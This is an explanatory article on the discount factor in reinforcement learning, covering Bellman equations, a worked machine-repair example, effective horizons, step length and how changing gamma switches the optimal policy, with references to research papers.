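# The discount factor in reinforcement learning and its effect on learned behaviour

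## What is the discount factor, and why do reinforcement learning problems have one?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. After each decision the agent receives a number, called the reward, and the goal of training is to find a way of acting that collects as much reward as possible over time. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to play board games, control robots and train language models.

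An agent that tries to collect as much reward as possible over time needs a way to compare rewards that come early with rewards that come late. Most reinforcement learning does this with a single number between 0 and 1, the discount factor, written γ (gamma). A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 counts for 0.9 after one step, 0.81 after two and about 0.35 after ten. Discounting is older than reinforcement learning. Richard Bellman was already studying discounted totals in the 1950s as part of dynamic programming, the mathematics of planning when the planner knows how the world works.

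### A machine that wears out

Suppose a workshop has one machine, which is either good or worn each Monday. A good machine runs for the week, earns 10, and has a one in four chance of being worn by the next Monday. If the machine is worn, the owner can either run it for the week and earn 4, or pay 2 and spend the week repairing it.

| State | Action | Reward this week | State next Monday |
|---|---|---|---|
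| Good | Run | 10 | Good (probability 0.75) or worn (0.25) |
| Worn | Run | 4 | Worn |
| Worn | Repair | −2 | Good |

The table is a complete Markov decision process (MDP), a model made of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. "Markov" means that the next state is assumed to depend only on the current state and action, so how often the owner has repaired the machine before makes no difference. If a real machine's history did matter, the modeller would have to include it in the state, for instance by splitting "worn" into "worn once" and "worn twice".

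A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probabilities of the actions, in each state. Leaving aside policies that toss a coin, the workshop has only two that ignore the date: never repair, and always repair a worn machine. To compare them the owner needs a measure of what each one brings in. The discounted return is the sum of the rewards from now on, each with its weight:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

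The value of a state under a policy, V(s), is the expected discounted return from that state when the agent follows the policy. It has to be an expectation because wear is random.

Let gamma be 0.8 and suppose the owner never repairs. A worn machine then earns 4 every week for ever, so its value is 4 + 3.2 + 2.56 + …, which adds up to 4/(1 − 0.8) = 20. The good machine is more awkward, because nobody knows in which week it will wear out. Here a property of the return helps: the return from today equals today's reward plus gamma times the return from tomorrow. Taking expectations on both sides gives the Bellman equation:

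V(s) = expected reward now + γ × expected value of the next state

For the good machine, this gives V(good) = 10 + 0.8 × (0.75 × V(good) + 0.25 × 20). The right-hand side simplifies to 14 + 0.6 × V(good), so V(good) = 35.

For the policy of always repairing, the same method involves two unknowns and gives values of 40 for a good machine and 30 for a worn one. These values are higher than the other policy's from both starting states, so always repairing is the optimal policy at this gamma. A second form of the Bellman equation gives the optimal values directly, by using the action in each state that makes the right-hand side largest.

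All of this depends on the weights being powers of one number. Other schedules exist, such as the hyperbolic weight 1/(1 + κt), where κ is a positive constant. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) mention several in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, but set them aside because they lack the convenient properties of geometric weights. One such property is that a week's delay always reduces a reward's weight by the same fraction, so the best action for a worn machine is the same in March as in October. With a fixed closing date, the best action can depend on how much time is left. Dewanto and Gallagher give the example of basketball, where a shot from beyond half court is the right choice only in the final seconds.

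### Four reasons to discount

Writers on reinforcement learning usually give four justifications for gamma, often together. The justifications are independent, and a value of gamma that suits one may be quite wrong for another.

Sometimes earlier reward is worth more. Money in hand can earn interest, and inflation reduces the value of money that comes late. Dewanto and Gallagher note that a discount factor of γ corresponds to an interest rate of (1 − γ)/γ per step, so we can check whether a given γ is plausible as a preference. At 0.99 the rate is about 1% per step. At the workshop's 0.8 it is 25% a week, which no ordinary business would pay to borrow, so that figure would need some other defence. Outside finance, a preference for early reward mostly means a preference for speed. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) describes an agent that earns 1 for reaching a goal, with γ at 0.99.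 Arriving in 15 steps is worth 0.86 and arriving in 17 steps is worth 0.84, which gives the agent a small incentive to hurry.

A different case for gamma rests on the chance that everything stops. Suppose the owner does not mind waiting at all, but each week there is a one-in-five chance that the landlord shuts the workshop for good, whatever the owner has been doing. The first week is certain. The workshop is still open t weeks later with probability 0.8^t, so the reward due in that week adds 0.8^t times its expected size to the expected total. Summed over all weeks, that is the discounted sum with gamma at 0.8. In general, if N is the number of steps before the end and the process stops after each step with probability 1 − γ, then

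E[r₀ + r₁ + … up to the end] = Σ Pr(N > t) × E[r_t] = Σ γ^t × E[r_t]

where E[r_t] is the expected reward at step t if the process is still going. An undiscounted process with a random end and an endless process with discounting therefore give every policy the same expected return, and so the same optimal policy.

Under this reading, an engineer can estimate gamma from how long a system is likely to last. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) considers a plant whose controller acts once an hour and which has a 70% chance of lasting twenty years. Twenty years is roughly 175,000 hourly steps, which gives a gamma of about 0.999998. A gamma of 0.99 would imply that the same plant lasts 100 hours on average, or about four days.

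However, the match holds only for expected totals. A worn machine that the owner never repairs has a discounted return of exactly 20. Under the landlord's threat, it brings in 4 with probability one fifth and otherwise 8, 12 or more, with an average of 20. An owner who fears bad luck would not treat the two situations alike. The chance of stopping must also be the same in every state and for every action. If a worn machine could burn the workshop down, a single gamma would misrepresent the risk, and the fire would belong in the transition probabilities. The two readings can also differ when the objective is not a plain expected sum. *A Constrained Randomized Shortest-Paths Framework for Optimal Exploration* (2018) notes that they coincide in standard MDPs but take distinct forms in its own framework, which deliberately keeps some randomness in the agent's route.

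The next reason is mathematical. Some tasks are episodic, meaning that they end and restart, as a chess game or a chatbot conversation does. Others are continuing and never end, like the workshop without the threat from the landlord. In a continuing task, the plain sum of rewards can be infinite. Never repairing brings in 4 + 4 + 4 + …, and always repairing also adds up to infinity, so we can't use the sums to choose between them, although one policy is plainly better. If gamma is below 1 and rewards have a maximum, the return cannot exceed that maximum divided by 1 − γ, which for the workshop is 10/0.2 = 50. Every policy then has a finite value, so we can compare them. This argument doesn't depend on the owner's wishes or the machine's prospects. It works equally well with gamma at 0.5 or 0.999, and there are other remedies, such as comparing the average reward per week.

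Episodic tasks do not have this problem as long as the episodes are sure to end, so gamma can be exactly 1. Murphy recommends that setting when the length of the task is known in advance. Discounting an episodic task can change what the agent aims for. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) analyses this effect for tasks that give a reward of 1 on success and nothing otherwise. If an episode stops as soon as the agent succeeds, success at step T is worth γ^T, and an agent that maximises the discounted return may give up some reliability for speed. With gamma at 0.99, for example, a policy that succeeds 80% of the time after 5 steps scores 0.76, while one that succeeds 85% of the time after 15 steps scores 0.73. If every episode runs to the same fixed length and the reward comes at the end, all policies are discounted by the same factor and their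 ranking does not change.

Value iteration finds optimal values by starting from any guess, putting it into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, and repeating with the result as the next guess. It relies on this update being a contraction, which means that the update shrinks the largest gap between any two sets of values to at most a fixed fraction of its size. Repeating a contraction leads to the same answer from every starting guess. The Bellman update is a contraction when gamma is below 1, because the guess enters only through the value of the next state, which gamma multiplies, and neither averaging over next states nor picking the best action can widen the largest gap.

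In the workshop example, the optimal values are 40 and 30. Starting from a guess of zero for both states, the first three rounds give 10 and 4, then 16.8 and 7.2, then 21.5 and 11.4. The larger of the two errors falls from 40 to 30, then 23.2, then 18.6, so each round's error is at most 0.8 times the previous one. With gamma at 0.99, the guaranteed reduction would be only 1% per round, and with gamma at 1, this argument would give no guarantee. Dewanto and Gallagher point out that basic value iteration for average reward, which has no discount, may fail to converge.

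The convergence guarantee is also weaker in reinforcement learning than in planning. Value iteration needs the whole table of probabilities and rewards, but a learning agent usually has only a record of transitions it has experienced, and it corrects its estimates one transition at a time. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026), dynamic programming converges at a geometric rate, while learning from samples has a slower guaranteed rate, and only if the agent explores enough. A gamma below 1 helps these algorithms, but it does not generally guarantee convergence once a neural network replaces the table of values.

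### Gamma in the objective and gamma in the algorithm

Interest rates and landlords are facts about the workshop. An owner who sets gamma wrongly for these will get a good solution to the wrong problem. Infinite sums and slow convergence are difficulties in the calculation. Dewanto and Gallagher make the same distinction. They count gamma as part of the description of the environment if the environment has an inherent notion of discounting. Otherwise, they call the discount factor "artificial" and count it as part of the solution method.

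Gamma can stand for how much future rewards matter or for a setting that makes training work, and in many applications designers can't determine its value by observing the world. Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, list the discount factor among the non-trivial design choices in formulating a real problem as reinforcement learning. A designer who picks 0.99 may have either meaning in mind, or may not have considered the question.

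The evaluation discount factor is the gamma ultimately used to judge a policy, while the planning discount factor is the gamma given to the algorithm. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) treat the evaluation discount factor as fixed by the problem and the planning discount factor as a parameter that the algorithm's user may set freely. They call the planning discount factor the "guidance" discount factor, as do Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020) in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*.

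Suppose the workshop owner judges policies at 0.8 but gives the planning software a gamma of 0.5. At 0.5, a worn machine is worth 8 if it keeps running and about 6.7 under the policy of always repairing, so the software recommends never repairing. At the owner's 0.8, that policy is worth 20 from the worn state, while the best policy is worth 30. The 8 and the 20 describe the same policy in the same state, but they can't be meaningfully compared because values at different gammas are on different scales. Jiang and colleagues define the planning loss as the largest shortfall from the best policy over all states, measured with the evaluation discount factor and the true probabilities. Here the loss is 10, because the shortfall from the good state is only 5.

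When the planner has the true model, the only reason to plan with a discount factor lower than the gamma the owner cares about is to save computation, according to Jiang and colleagues, and the resulting policy may be worse. But the owner of a real machine does not know that the chance of wear is one in four, and has only an estimate from watching the machine for some weeks. Jiang and colleagues show that with an estimated model, a lower planning discount factor can lead to a better policy, even when that policy is judged by the owner's higher gamma.

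## How far ahead does an agent with a given discount factor look?

An agent with any γ above zero gives some weight to every future reward, however late, so how far ahead it looks depends on where most of that weight lies. The usual measure is the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 steps for a γ of 0.9 and 100 steps for 0.99.

### The effective horizon and the half-life

The formula 1/(1 − γ) is the sum of all the weights, S = 1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + … Everything after the first term is γ times the whole series, so S = 1 + γS, which gives S = 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, an agent that receives a reward of 1 at every step forever has a return of 100, the same as an agent that receives 1 at each of 100 undiscounted steps and then nothing.

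Random termination gives the same number, because γ^t is then the probability of reaching step t, and these probabilities sum to the expected number of steps. The workshop under the landlord's threat lasts five weeks on average, but actual lifetimes vary widely, and about a third of the time it is still open after five weeks.

The weights from step n onwards add up to γ^n/(1 − γ), which is a fraction γ^n of the total, so the first n steps hold a fraction 1 − γ^n. When γ is near 1 and n equals the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), γ^n is close to 1/e, or 0.37. About 63% of the weight therefore falls within the effective horizon.

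Some researchers prefer the half-life, the number of steps after which a reward's weight has halved. Solving γ^h = 1/2 gives h = ln 2/(−ln γ). The first h steps also carry half of the total weight, since their share is 1 − γ^h. For γ near 1, the half-life is about 0.69 times the effective horizon.

| Gamma | Effective horizon (steps) | Share of weight within it | Half-life (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
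| 0.9 | 10 | 65.1% | 6.6 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 63.4% | 69 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 63.2% | 693 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 63.2% | 6,931 |

Small changes in gamma matter much more near 1 than at lower values, so it often makes sense to compare settings by horizon. In *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026) used gammas of 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on up to 0.998, each with roughly double the horizon of the one before. They then trained agents to collect 40 rewards from two clusters on a grid. A horizon of about 16 steps (gamma = 0.938) worked best when the clusters were tight, and about 32 steps (gamma = 0.969) worked best when the rewards were more spread out, although the two gammas differ by only about 0.03.

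### How much lies beyond the horizon

Suppose a planner adds up rewards for H steps and ignores the rest. If no reward exceeds r_max, the ignored part is at most

r_max × (γ^H + γ^(H+1) + …) = γ^H × r_max/(1 − γ)

To keep this below some tolerance ε, the planner needs

H ≥ ln(ε(1 − γ)/r_max)/ln γ

This number is the truncation horizon. With γ at 0.99 and ε at 1% of the maximum one-step reward, it is ln(0.0001)/ln(0.99), or about 916 steps. A planner that stopped at the effective horizon of 100 steps could miss up to 36.6 times that maximum reward. The gap matters in practice because, as Jiang and colleagues note, planners that search a tree of possible futures usually set their depth to 1/(1 − γ).

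The ratio of the truncation horizon to the effective horizon rises with the discount factor. For the same tolerance, the truncation horizon is 66 steps at γ = 0.9, which is under seven effective horizons, and about 138,000 steps at γ = 0.9999, which is nearly fourteen. The ratio rises because the tolerance stays fixed while the total discounted reward that could be lost grows with 1/(1 − γ).

The horizon also depends on what the tolerance is a percentage of. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines it as the number of steps that hold all but a fraction ε of the total weight. With a gamma of 0.99 and an ε of 1%, the horizon is 459 steps. This is half the earlier figure because the total weight is 100, so 1% of it is a whole step's reward.

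These formulas have two main uses. In proofs, they let a theorist replace an infinite-horizon problem with a finite one and bound the resulting error. *A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL* (2025) does this with a slightly longer horizon that is easier to write, (1/(1 − γ)) × ln(4V_max/ε), where V_max is the largest possible return and the loss is at most ε/4. The algorithm it studies still plans over the infinite horizon. In training, engineers can use the truncation horizon to decide how long to run an episode. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) adds that many steps to the nominal length of an episode, so that the missing later rewards have little effect on value estimates within the nominal part.

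Rewards beyond both the effective horizon of 100 steps and the truncation horizon of 916 can still affect behaviour if they are large enough. Suppose an agent with gamma at 0.99 must choose between a reward of 1 now and a single reward 500 steps away. The distant reward has a weight of about 0.0066, so the agent prefers it if it is larger than about 152. At 1,000 steps, the reward would have to exceed about 23,000, which a very large bonus for finishing a long task may well do. The truncation horizon accounts for reward size only through r_max. If the largest possible reward is a thousand times bigger and the tolerance stays the same, the horizon grows by 687 steps.

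Even a small distant reward can determine which action an agent chooses if the nearer rewards are equal. Only differences between actions affect the choice, so when two actions bring the same rewards for 2,000 steps, the later rewards decide between them. This holds for exact values. An agent that estimates values from experience may fail to detect such a small difference, in which case estimation error as well as gamma limits how far ahead it looks.

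### Gamma depends on the length of a step

These horizons are measured in steps, and a step can last a week in a workshop or a few milliseconds in a robot. Programs that learn video games often choose an action once and repeat it for several frames. *An Analysis of Frame-skipping in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that repeating each action d times turns a problem with discount factor γ into one with discount factor γ^d, in which each new step's reward is the discounted sum of the d old ones. An agent with a gamma of 0.99 per decision and four frames per decision therefore has a gamma of 0.99^(1/4) per frame, or about 0.9975. Someone who reads 0.99 as a per-frame figure will think the agent's horizon is about a quarter of its real length.

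At four frames per decision, the half-life of 69 decisions converts exactly to 276 frames. The effective horizon converts only approximately, because 100 decisions are 400 frames, while 1/(1 − γ) with the per-frame gamma gives 398.5.

Mixing the two measures causes larger errors. When OpenAI (2018) announced a system that played the video game Dota 2, it gave a half-life of 46 seconds for a gamma of 0.998. The game ran at 30 frames per second and the system observed every fourth frame, so a step took 0.133 seconds. The project's later paper, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), instead defines the horizon as the step length multiplied by 1/(1 − γ), and gives 180 seconds for a gamma of 0.9993. Under that definition, the earlier gamma of 0.998 has a horizon of 67 seconds.

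For a task that runs in real time, the designer can first choose how much to discount rewards per second, then calculate γ from that. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) derives the formula from the property that an extra delay of a given length always reduces a reward's weight by the same fraction. The only continuous weights with this property have the form e^(−λt), where t is the delay and λ is a constant, so a step of length h needs γ = e^(−λh).

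Changing the control rate without changing gamma changes the agent's objective. Consider a robot that makes 10 decisions per second with gamma at 0.99, which gives an effective horizon of 10 seconds. If an engineer installs a controller that makes 50 decisions per second and leaves gamma alone, the horizon falls to 2 seconds, and the weight of a reward 10 seconds away falls from 0.37 to 0.007. The robot would previously have passed up an immediate reward of 1 to get a reward of 4 ten seconds later, but now it takes the 1. To preserve the old preferences, the engineer would need to raise gamma to 0.99^(1/5), or about 0.998.

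Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, note that with a fixed gamma, the horizon in seconds shrinks towards zero as the steps get shorter. They rescale gamma as above and also multiply each reward by the step length. Without the reward scaling, a robot that earns a reward at every step for staying upright would earn five times as much per second at 50 decisions per second as at 10.

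Other researchers use the simpler formula γ = 1 − Δt/τ, where Δt is the step length and τ is the desired horizon in seconds. *Variable-Impedance Muscle Coordination under Slow-Rate Control Frequencies and Limited Observation Conditions* (2025) set τ to 2 seconds when training simulated legs to walk at 3 to 20 decisions per second. This gives a γ of 0.975 at the fastest rate and 0.833 at the slowest. The effective horizon is exactly 2 seconds at every rate, but a reward one second away still gets a slightly different weight, 0.60 at the fastest rate and 0.58 at the slowest.

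How long the horizon should be in seconds depends on the system. In *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control*, Holme, Rabault and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated rocket engine in which detonation waves travel around a ring. The wave pattern can take roughly 25 rotations around the ring to change substantially. A controller that acts once per rotation would need an effective horizon of at least 25 steps to cover such a change, which corresponds to a gamma of at least 0.96. With ten actions per rotation, the same horizon would be 250 steps, and gamma would need to be at least 0.996.

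Rescaling gamma does not solve every problem with short steps. Tallec and colleagues rescaled it correctly, but the methods they tested based on Q-learning still performed badly when steps were short. Q-learning estimates the value of each action in each state. When a step is very short, one action hardly changes the return, so the values of all the actions are almost equal and small estimation errors can put them in the wrong order.

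### Discounting compared with a fixed number of steps

A hard cut-off is an alternative to gradual discounting. It counts the next H rewards in full and ignores all later ones. *Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths* (2023) covers both methods by treating the weight on each reward as the probability that the episode lasts long enough to reach it. If the episode is certain to end after H steps, the first H weights are 1 and the rest are 0, instead of the powers of gamma.

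If the chance of stopping is the same at every step, the expected number of remaining steps never changes, whereas a known deadline gets closer with each step. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out that the value of a finite task can depend on the time because fewer decisions remain near the end.

Suppose the workshop owner keeps gamma at 0.8 but knows the closing date. With one week left, running a worn machine earns 4 and repairing it costs 2. With two weeks left, running is worth 7.2 and repairing 6. With three weeks left, repairing is worth 11.4 and running only 9.8. The owner should therefore repair a worn machine until the last two weeks and then let it run. The best values for the worn machine, 4, 7.2 and 11.4, match the first three rounds of value iteration from a guess of zero, because each round adds one more week to the time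 left.

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) gives a starker example. An agent can stay put for no reward, or jump for a reward of 1 into a trap that gives a reward of −1 at every later step. If the episode has a fixed length, the best plan is to wait and jump at the last step. An agent that does not know how much time is left cannot learn this plan, and the best it can do in an episode of more than one step is to stay put. In an endless version with discounting, jumping is worth 1 − γ/(1 − γ), so the best policy is to jump immediately if γ is below 0.5 and never to jump if it is above 0.5.

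Pardo and colleagues also gave a simulated hopping robot the remaining time as an input. In 300-step episodes, it learned to throw itself forward at the end to gain extra distance, and would have fallen if the simulation had continued. That is the right behaviour if the task ends there. If the time limit is only a convenience for training, the algorithm should add the estimated value of the last state when the limit ends an episode. With that correction, a robot trained in 200-step episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps.

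A cut-off can also move with the agent, so that the agent always plans for the next H steps. Such an agent has no deadline, but it can keep putting things off. With a window of ten steps and no discounting, an agent facing the trap plans to wait nine steps and then jump. One step later the window has moved, so the best plan is again to wait nine steps, and the agent never jumps. A discounting agent doesn't keep revising its plan like this, because the weights on all remaining rewards change by the same factor as time passes.

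Moving windows have advantages for learning. In *Fixed-Horizon Temporal Difference Methods for Stable Reinforcement Learning*, De Asis, Chan and colleagues (2019) learned a separate set of values for every horizon from 1 to H, computing each set from the values for a shorter horizon. No set is updated from its own estimates, which removes one cause of unstable training. Gamma can also be 1, even in a task that never ends. In the basic method, storage and computation grow in proportion to H.

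Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, use "effective horizon" differently, for a measure of how hard a problem is to solve that is unrelated to gamma. Roughly, it is the number of steps an algorithm must search exhaustively before it can estimate the value of the remaining steps by random play, with an allowance for how many random trials that takes. They set gamma to 1 throughout, which would make 1/(1 − γ) infinite, but their measure is at most 10.2 for the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway. It can also stay small when every reward arrives at the end of a long episode, as long as random play leads to more reward on average after a good first action than after a bad one.

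## Why does changing the discount factor change which policy is optimal?

Raising γ gives later rewards more weight. If one policy collects more reward early and another collects more late, the second may overtake the first at some value of γ, called a switching point. Some pairs of policies have no switching point, many have one, and a few have several.

### A small reward now or a larger one later

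*Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) describes an MDP in which only state 0 offers a choice of actions. The agent can go left and receive a reward of 1 immediately, or go right and receive a reward of 2 after five time steps. Both routes lead back to state 0, and the task never ends.

To find the switching point we need a timing convention. In the formula for the return, the current step's reward has weight 1, so a reward on the fifth step has weight γ^4. Suppose that both loops take five steps and the larger reward comes on the fifth. Then

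always left: 1 + γ^5 + γ^10 + … = 1/(1 − γ^5)

always right: 2γ^4 + 2γ^9 + 2γ^14 + … = 2γ^4/(1 − γ^5)

The denominators are equal, so going right is better when 2γ^4 > 1, that is, when γ is above about 0.84. If "after five time steps" means that five full steps pass before the reward arrives, the reward's weight is γ^5 and the switching point is about 0.87.

Going right earns 0.4 per step in the long run and going left earns 0.2. An agent with γ = 0.8 still goes left every time, even if it had learned every value exactly. Naik and colleagues point out that algorithms such as Q-learning choose whichever action has the highest discounted value. They write that for these algorithms the discount factor "actually changes the problem being solved".

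The length of the loops also matters, because a shorter loop lets the agent collect its reward more often. If the left loop took three steps instead of five, the switching point would rise to about 0.94. If it took two steps, going left would earn 0.5 per step and be better at every γ.

### More patience can reverse a choice twice

Raising γ can move an agent from slow rewards back to quick ones, as in the "hazard fork" of Samiei and colleagues. The left branch gives a reward of 10 immediately. The right branch gives nothing on the first step, 50 on the second and −50 on the third, so its value is 50γ − 50γ². This is greater than 10 only when γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72, so raising γ above that range makes the left branch optimal again.

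| Gamma | Left branch | Right branch | Better branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | 8 | Left |
| 0.5 | 10 | 12.5 | Right |
| 0.8 | 10 | 8 | Left |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | Left |

Setting 50γ − 50γ² equal to 10 gives two switching points, at about 0.28 and 0.72. Between them, the discounted gain of 50 exceeds the discounted loss one step later by more than 10. An agent with γ near 0 goes left because it gives little weight to the gain. An agent with γ near 1 also goes left, because the loss almost cancels the gain.

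Samiei and colleagues also describe a "trap-jackpot" fork, in which one branch gives a reward of 10 on the first step and the right branch gives 200 on the fifth. The right branch is optimal when 200γ^4 exceeds 10, so the optimal policy changes only once as γ increases. They put this change at γ = 0.5, but the values in their table imply about 0.47.

Descartes' rule of signs, a result about polynomials, explains the difference between the forks. As the discount factor rises from 0 to 1, the better policy can switch at most as many times as the step-by-step difference between the two policies' expected rewards changes sign. In the trap-jackpot fork, the differences are −10, 0, 0, 0 and 200, which change sign once. In the hazard fork, they are −10, 50 and −50, which change sign twice.

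In the workshop example, the difference in expected reward between repairing a worn machine and running it changes sign only once. Repairing leaves the owner 6 worse off in the first week and better off on average in every later week. Investments usually follow this pattern, with all the costs before all the benefits, and more patience can then only favour investing. The optimal policy could switch a second time if a late cost followed the benefits, such as a mine having to pay to clean up its site after closing.

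### Why the number of switching points is finite

At a γ of 0.5 the best policy for the workshop is never to repair, and at 0.8 it is always to repair. To find where the change happens, we can leave γ as an unknown in the Bellman equations for always repairing:

V(worn) = −2 + γ × V(good)

V(good) = 10 + γ × (0.75 × V(good) + 0.25 × V(worn))

Solving the pair gives

V(worn) = (11.5γ − 2)/((1 − γ)(1 + 0.25γ))

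Never repairing is worth 4/(1 − γ) from the same state. The two policies have equal value when 11.5γ − 2 = 4 + γ, so the optimal policy switches at γ = 4/7, or about 0.57.

Both values are rational functions of γ, meaning one polynomial divided by another. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, explain why this holds in every finite MDP. A policy's Bellman equations are a system of linear equations, one for each state, in which γ appears only to the first power. Cramer's rule, a standard formula for solving such systems, gives each state's value as a ratio of two determinants. Computing a determinant involves only multiplying and adding the coefficients, so both determinants are polynomials in γ.

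The difference between two policies' values is also a rational function of γ, and it is zero only where its numerator is zero. The numerator is a polynomial, so it is either zero everywhere or has finitely many roots. Two policies therefore either have the same value at every γ or their order changes finitely many times. A finite MDP has finitely many policies that pick one fixed action in each state, and at least one of these is optimal at every γ, so the set of optimal policies changes at only finitely many switching points. Policies that are optimal just above the last switching point remain optimal however close γ gets to 1.

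Grand-Clément and Petrik also bound how many times the values of any two policies can cross as the discount factor changes. In an MDP with S states, the discount factors at which two policies have equal value from a given starting state are roots of a polynomial of degree 2S − 1. One root is always 1, so the values can cross at most 2S − 2 times below 1, which is 18 times for an MDP with ten states.

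The argument only works if the number of states is finite. For example, an agent might choose between entering an endless corridor and staying outside for a reward of zero. In the corridor, the reward per step is 1 for the first step, −1 for the next ten, 1 for the next hundred, and so on, with each block ten times as long as the last. As γ rises towards 1, the effective horizon extends into one block after another, so the better choice switches endlessly between entering and staying outside.

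### Two policies that alternate on any chosen intervals

Even in a finite MDP, the discount factors at which the optimal policy changes can fall almost anywhere between 0 and 1. Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that for any even number of chosen values in that range, there is an MDP with two actions and only two policies in which the optimal policy changes at exactly those values.

Grand-Clément and Petrik's construction has one decision. The first action gives a reward of 1 and ends all further reward, so its value is 1 at every γ. The second action leads through a chain of states with rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, which the designer can set freely. Its value is the polynomial r₀ + r₁γ + r₂γ² + …, which must cross 1 at each chosen γ and nowhere else. To find suitable rewards, they use Lagrange interpolation, which finds a polynomial that passes through given points. They require the value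 to be 1 at every chosen γ and 0.9 at γ = 0. With N − 1 switching points, these N conditions exactly determine the N rewards. The polynomial then equals 1 at as many points as its degree allows, so it must cross 1 at each of them rather than only touch it.

For switching points at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the formula is

value of the second action = 1 − 0.1 × (1 − γ/0.2)(1 − γ/0.4)(1 − γ/0.6)(1 − γ/0.8)

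Multiplying this out gives rewards of about 0.9, 1.04, −3.65, 5.21 and −2.60. The second action is optimal when γ is between 0.2 and 0.4 or between 0.6 and 0.8, and the first is optimal everywhere else. An engineer who tested γ at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 would find the first action best each time, and might wrongly conclude that γ made no difference.

The theorem shows that such switching is possible, but not how common it is. By the rule of signs, four switching points need at least four sign changes, so one action's rewards must repeatedly alternate between better and worse than the other's. In this example, the second action is also never better by more than about 0.004, although individual rewards are as large as 5. An agent that estimates values from experience would probably treat the two actions as tied.

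### A cliff, a wind and the difference between a new goal and faster learning

*Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (Zhou, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn, 2026) gives a larger example, a task called WindyCliff on a grid 300 cells wide and 150 high. The start and the goal are on the bottom row, 20 columns apart, and all the other cells in that row are cliff. After each move there is a 0.5% chance that wind pushes the agent three cells down. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. Stepping or being blown onto the cliff gives a reward of −100 and returns the agent to the start without ending the episode. All other rewards are zero.

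Zhou and colleagues used dynamic programming to compute the optimal route for a range of γ values. With a low γ, the best route is long and stays well away from the cliff. As γ rises, the best route gets shorter and passes closer to the edge.

Heavier discounting makes the agent less hurried here, although it normally does the opposite, because the penalty can arrive much sooner than the goal reward. With γ at 0.5, a reward of 10 on the twentieth step is worth about 0.00002, so delaying it further makes almost no difference. A step taken within reach of the wind carries a 0.5% chance of losing 100 immediately, which is an expected loss of 0.5. The agent therefore keeps away from the cliff and has little incentive to reach the goal sooner. With γ at 0.99, the same goal reward is worth about 8.3, and a detour reduces its value noticeably. Agents trained at this γ settled on a route of 28 steps.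 The shortest route that avoids the cliff takes 22 steps, while a route that climbs four rows, just high enough that a single gust cannot push the agent into the cliff, takes 28.

The experiment also tested stochastic resetting, which does not change the optimal policy. At each training step, the agent has a fixed chance of going straight back to the start. It keeps everything it has learned, and the algorithm makes no update for the jump. Resetting therefore changes which states the agent visits during training, but it does not change the rewards, the transition probabilities used in the updates or γ, so the Bellman equation for the optimal values stays the same.

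Resetting at a moderate rate made learning faster, but changing γ had little effect on how fast agents learned. Zhou and colleagues trained agents without resets at ten values of γ from 0.3 to 0.99 and recorded when each agent's route came within 1.5 times the optimal length for its own γ. This took roughly the same time at every value, although γ did affect which route the agents learned. The result is for one grid and one algorithm, and it doesn't contradict the guarantee for value iteration, which improves as γ falls.

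How the algorithm treats the jump is essential here. If it had recorded each reset as the end of an episode, with no reward to follow, it would have counted the value of the next state only when no reset occurred. With a reset probability of r, the agent would in effect have learned with a discount factor of γ(1 − r), and its route could have changed. The landlord's threat to the workshop works in the same way.

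### When the discount factor makes no difference

One policy is at least as good as another at every γ if its expected total reward up to each time step is at least as high. Its expected reward on individual steps can be lower, as long as the running total doesn't fall behind.

To see why, let D_t be the first policy's lead in total reward after step t, counting from step 0. Rearranging the discounted sum gives

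difference in value = (1 − γ) × (D₀ + γD₁ + γ²D₂ + …)

If no lead is negative, the right-hand side cannot be negative for any γ between 0 and 1.

A maze with fixed walls, no randomness and a single reward at the exit meets this condition. At every time step, the shortest route has collected at least as much reward as any other route, so it is optimal at every γ strictly between 0 and 1. At γ = 1, all routes that reach the exit tie. WindyCliff does not meet the condition because of its penalties and wind. Problems in which actions affect only the current reward also meet it. For example, an agent choosing advertisements for a stream of unrelated visitors should pick the best one for each visitor, whatever its γ.

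The condition is not necessary, however. Suppose the first policy's reward minus the second's is 1, then −3, then 3. The first policy's total reward is 2 lower after the second step, but the difference in value is 1 − 3γ + 3γ², which is positive at every γ.

Some changes to the rewards also preserve the ranking of policies. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number always does. Adding the same number c to every reward does so in a continuing task, because it changes the value of every policy in every state by c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ). The differences in value between policies stay the same, so no switching point moves.

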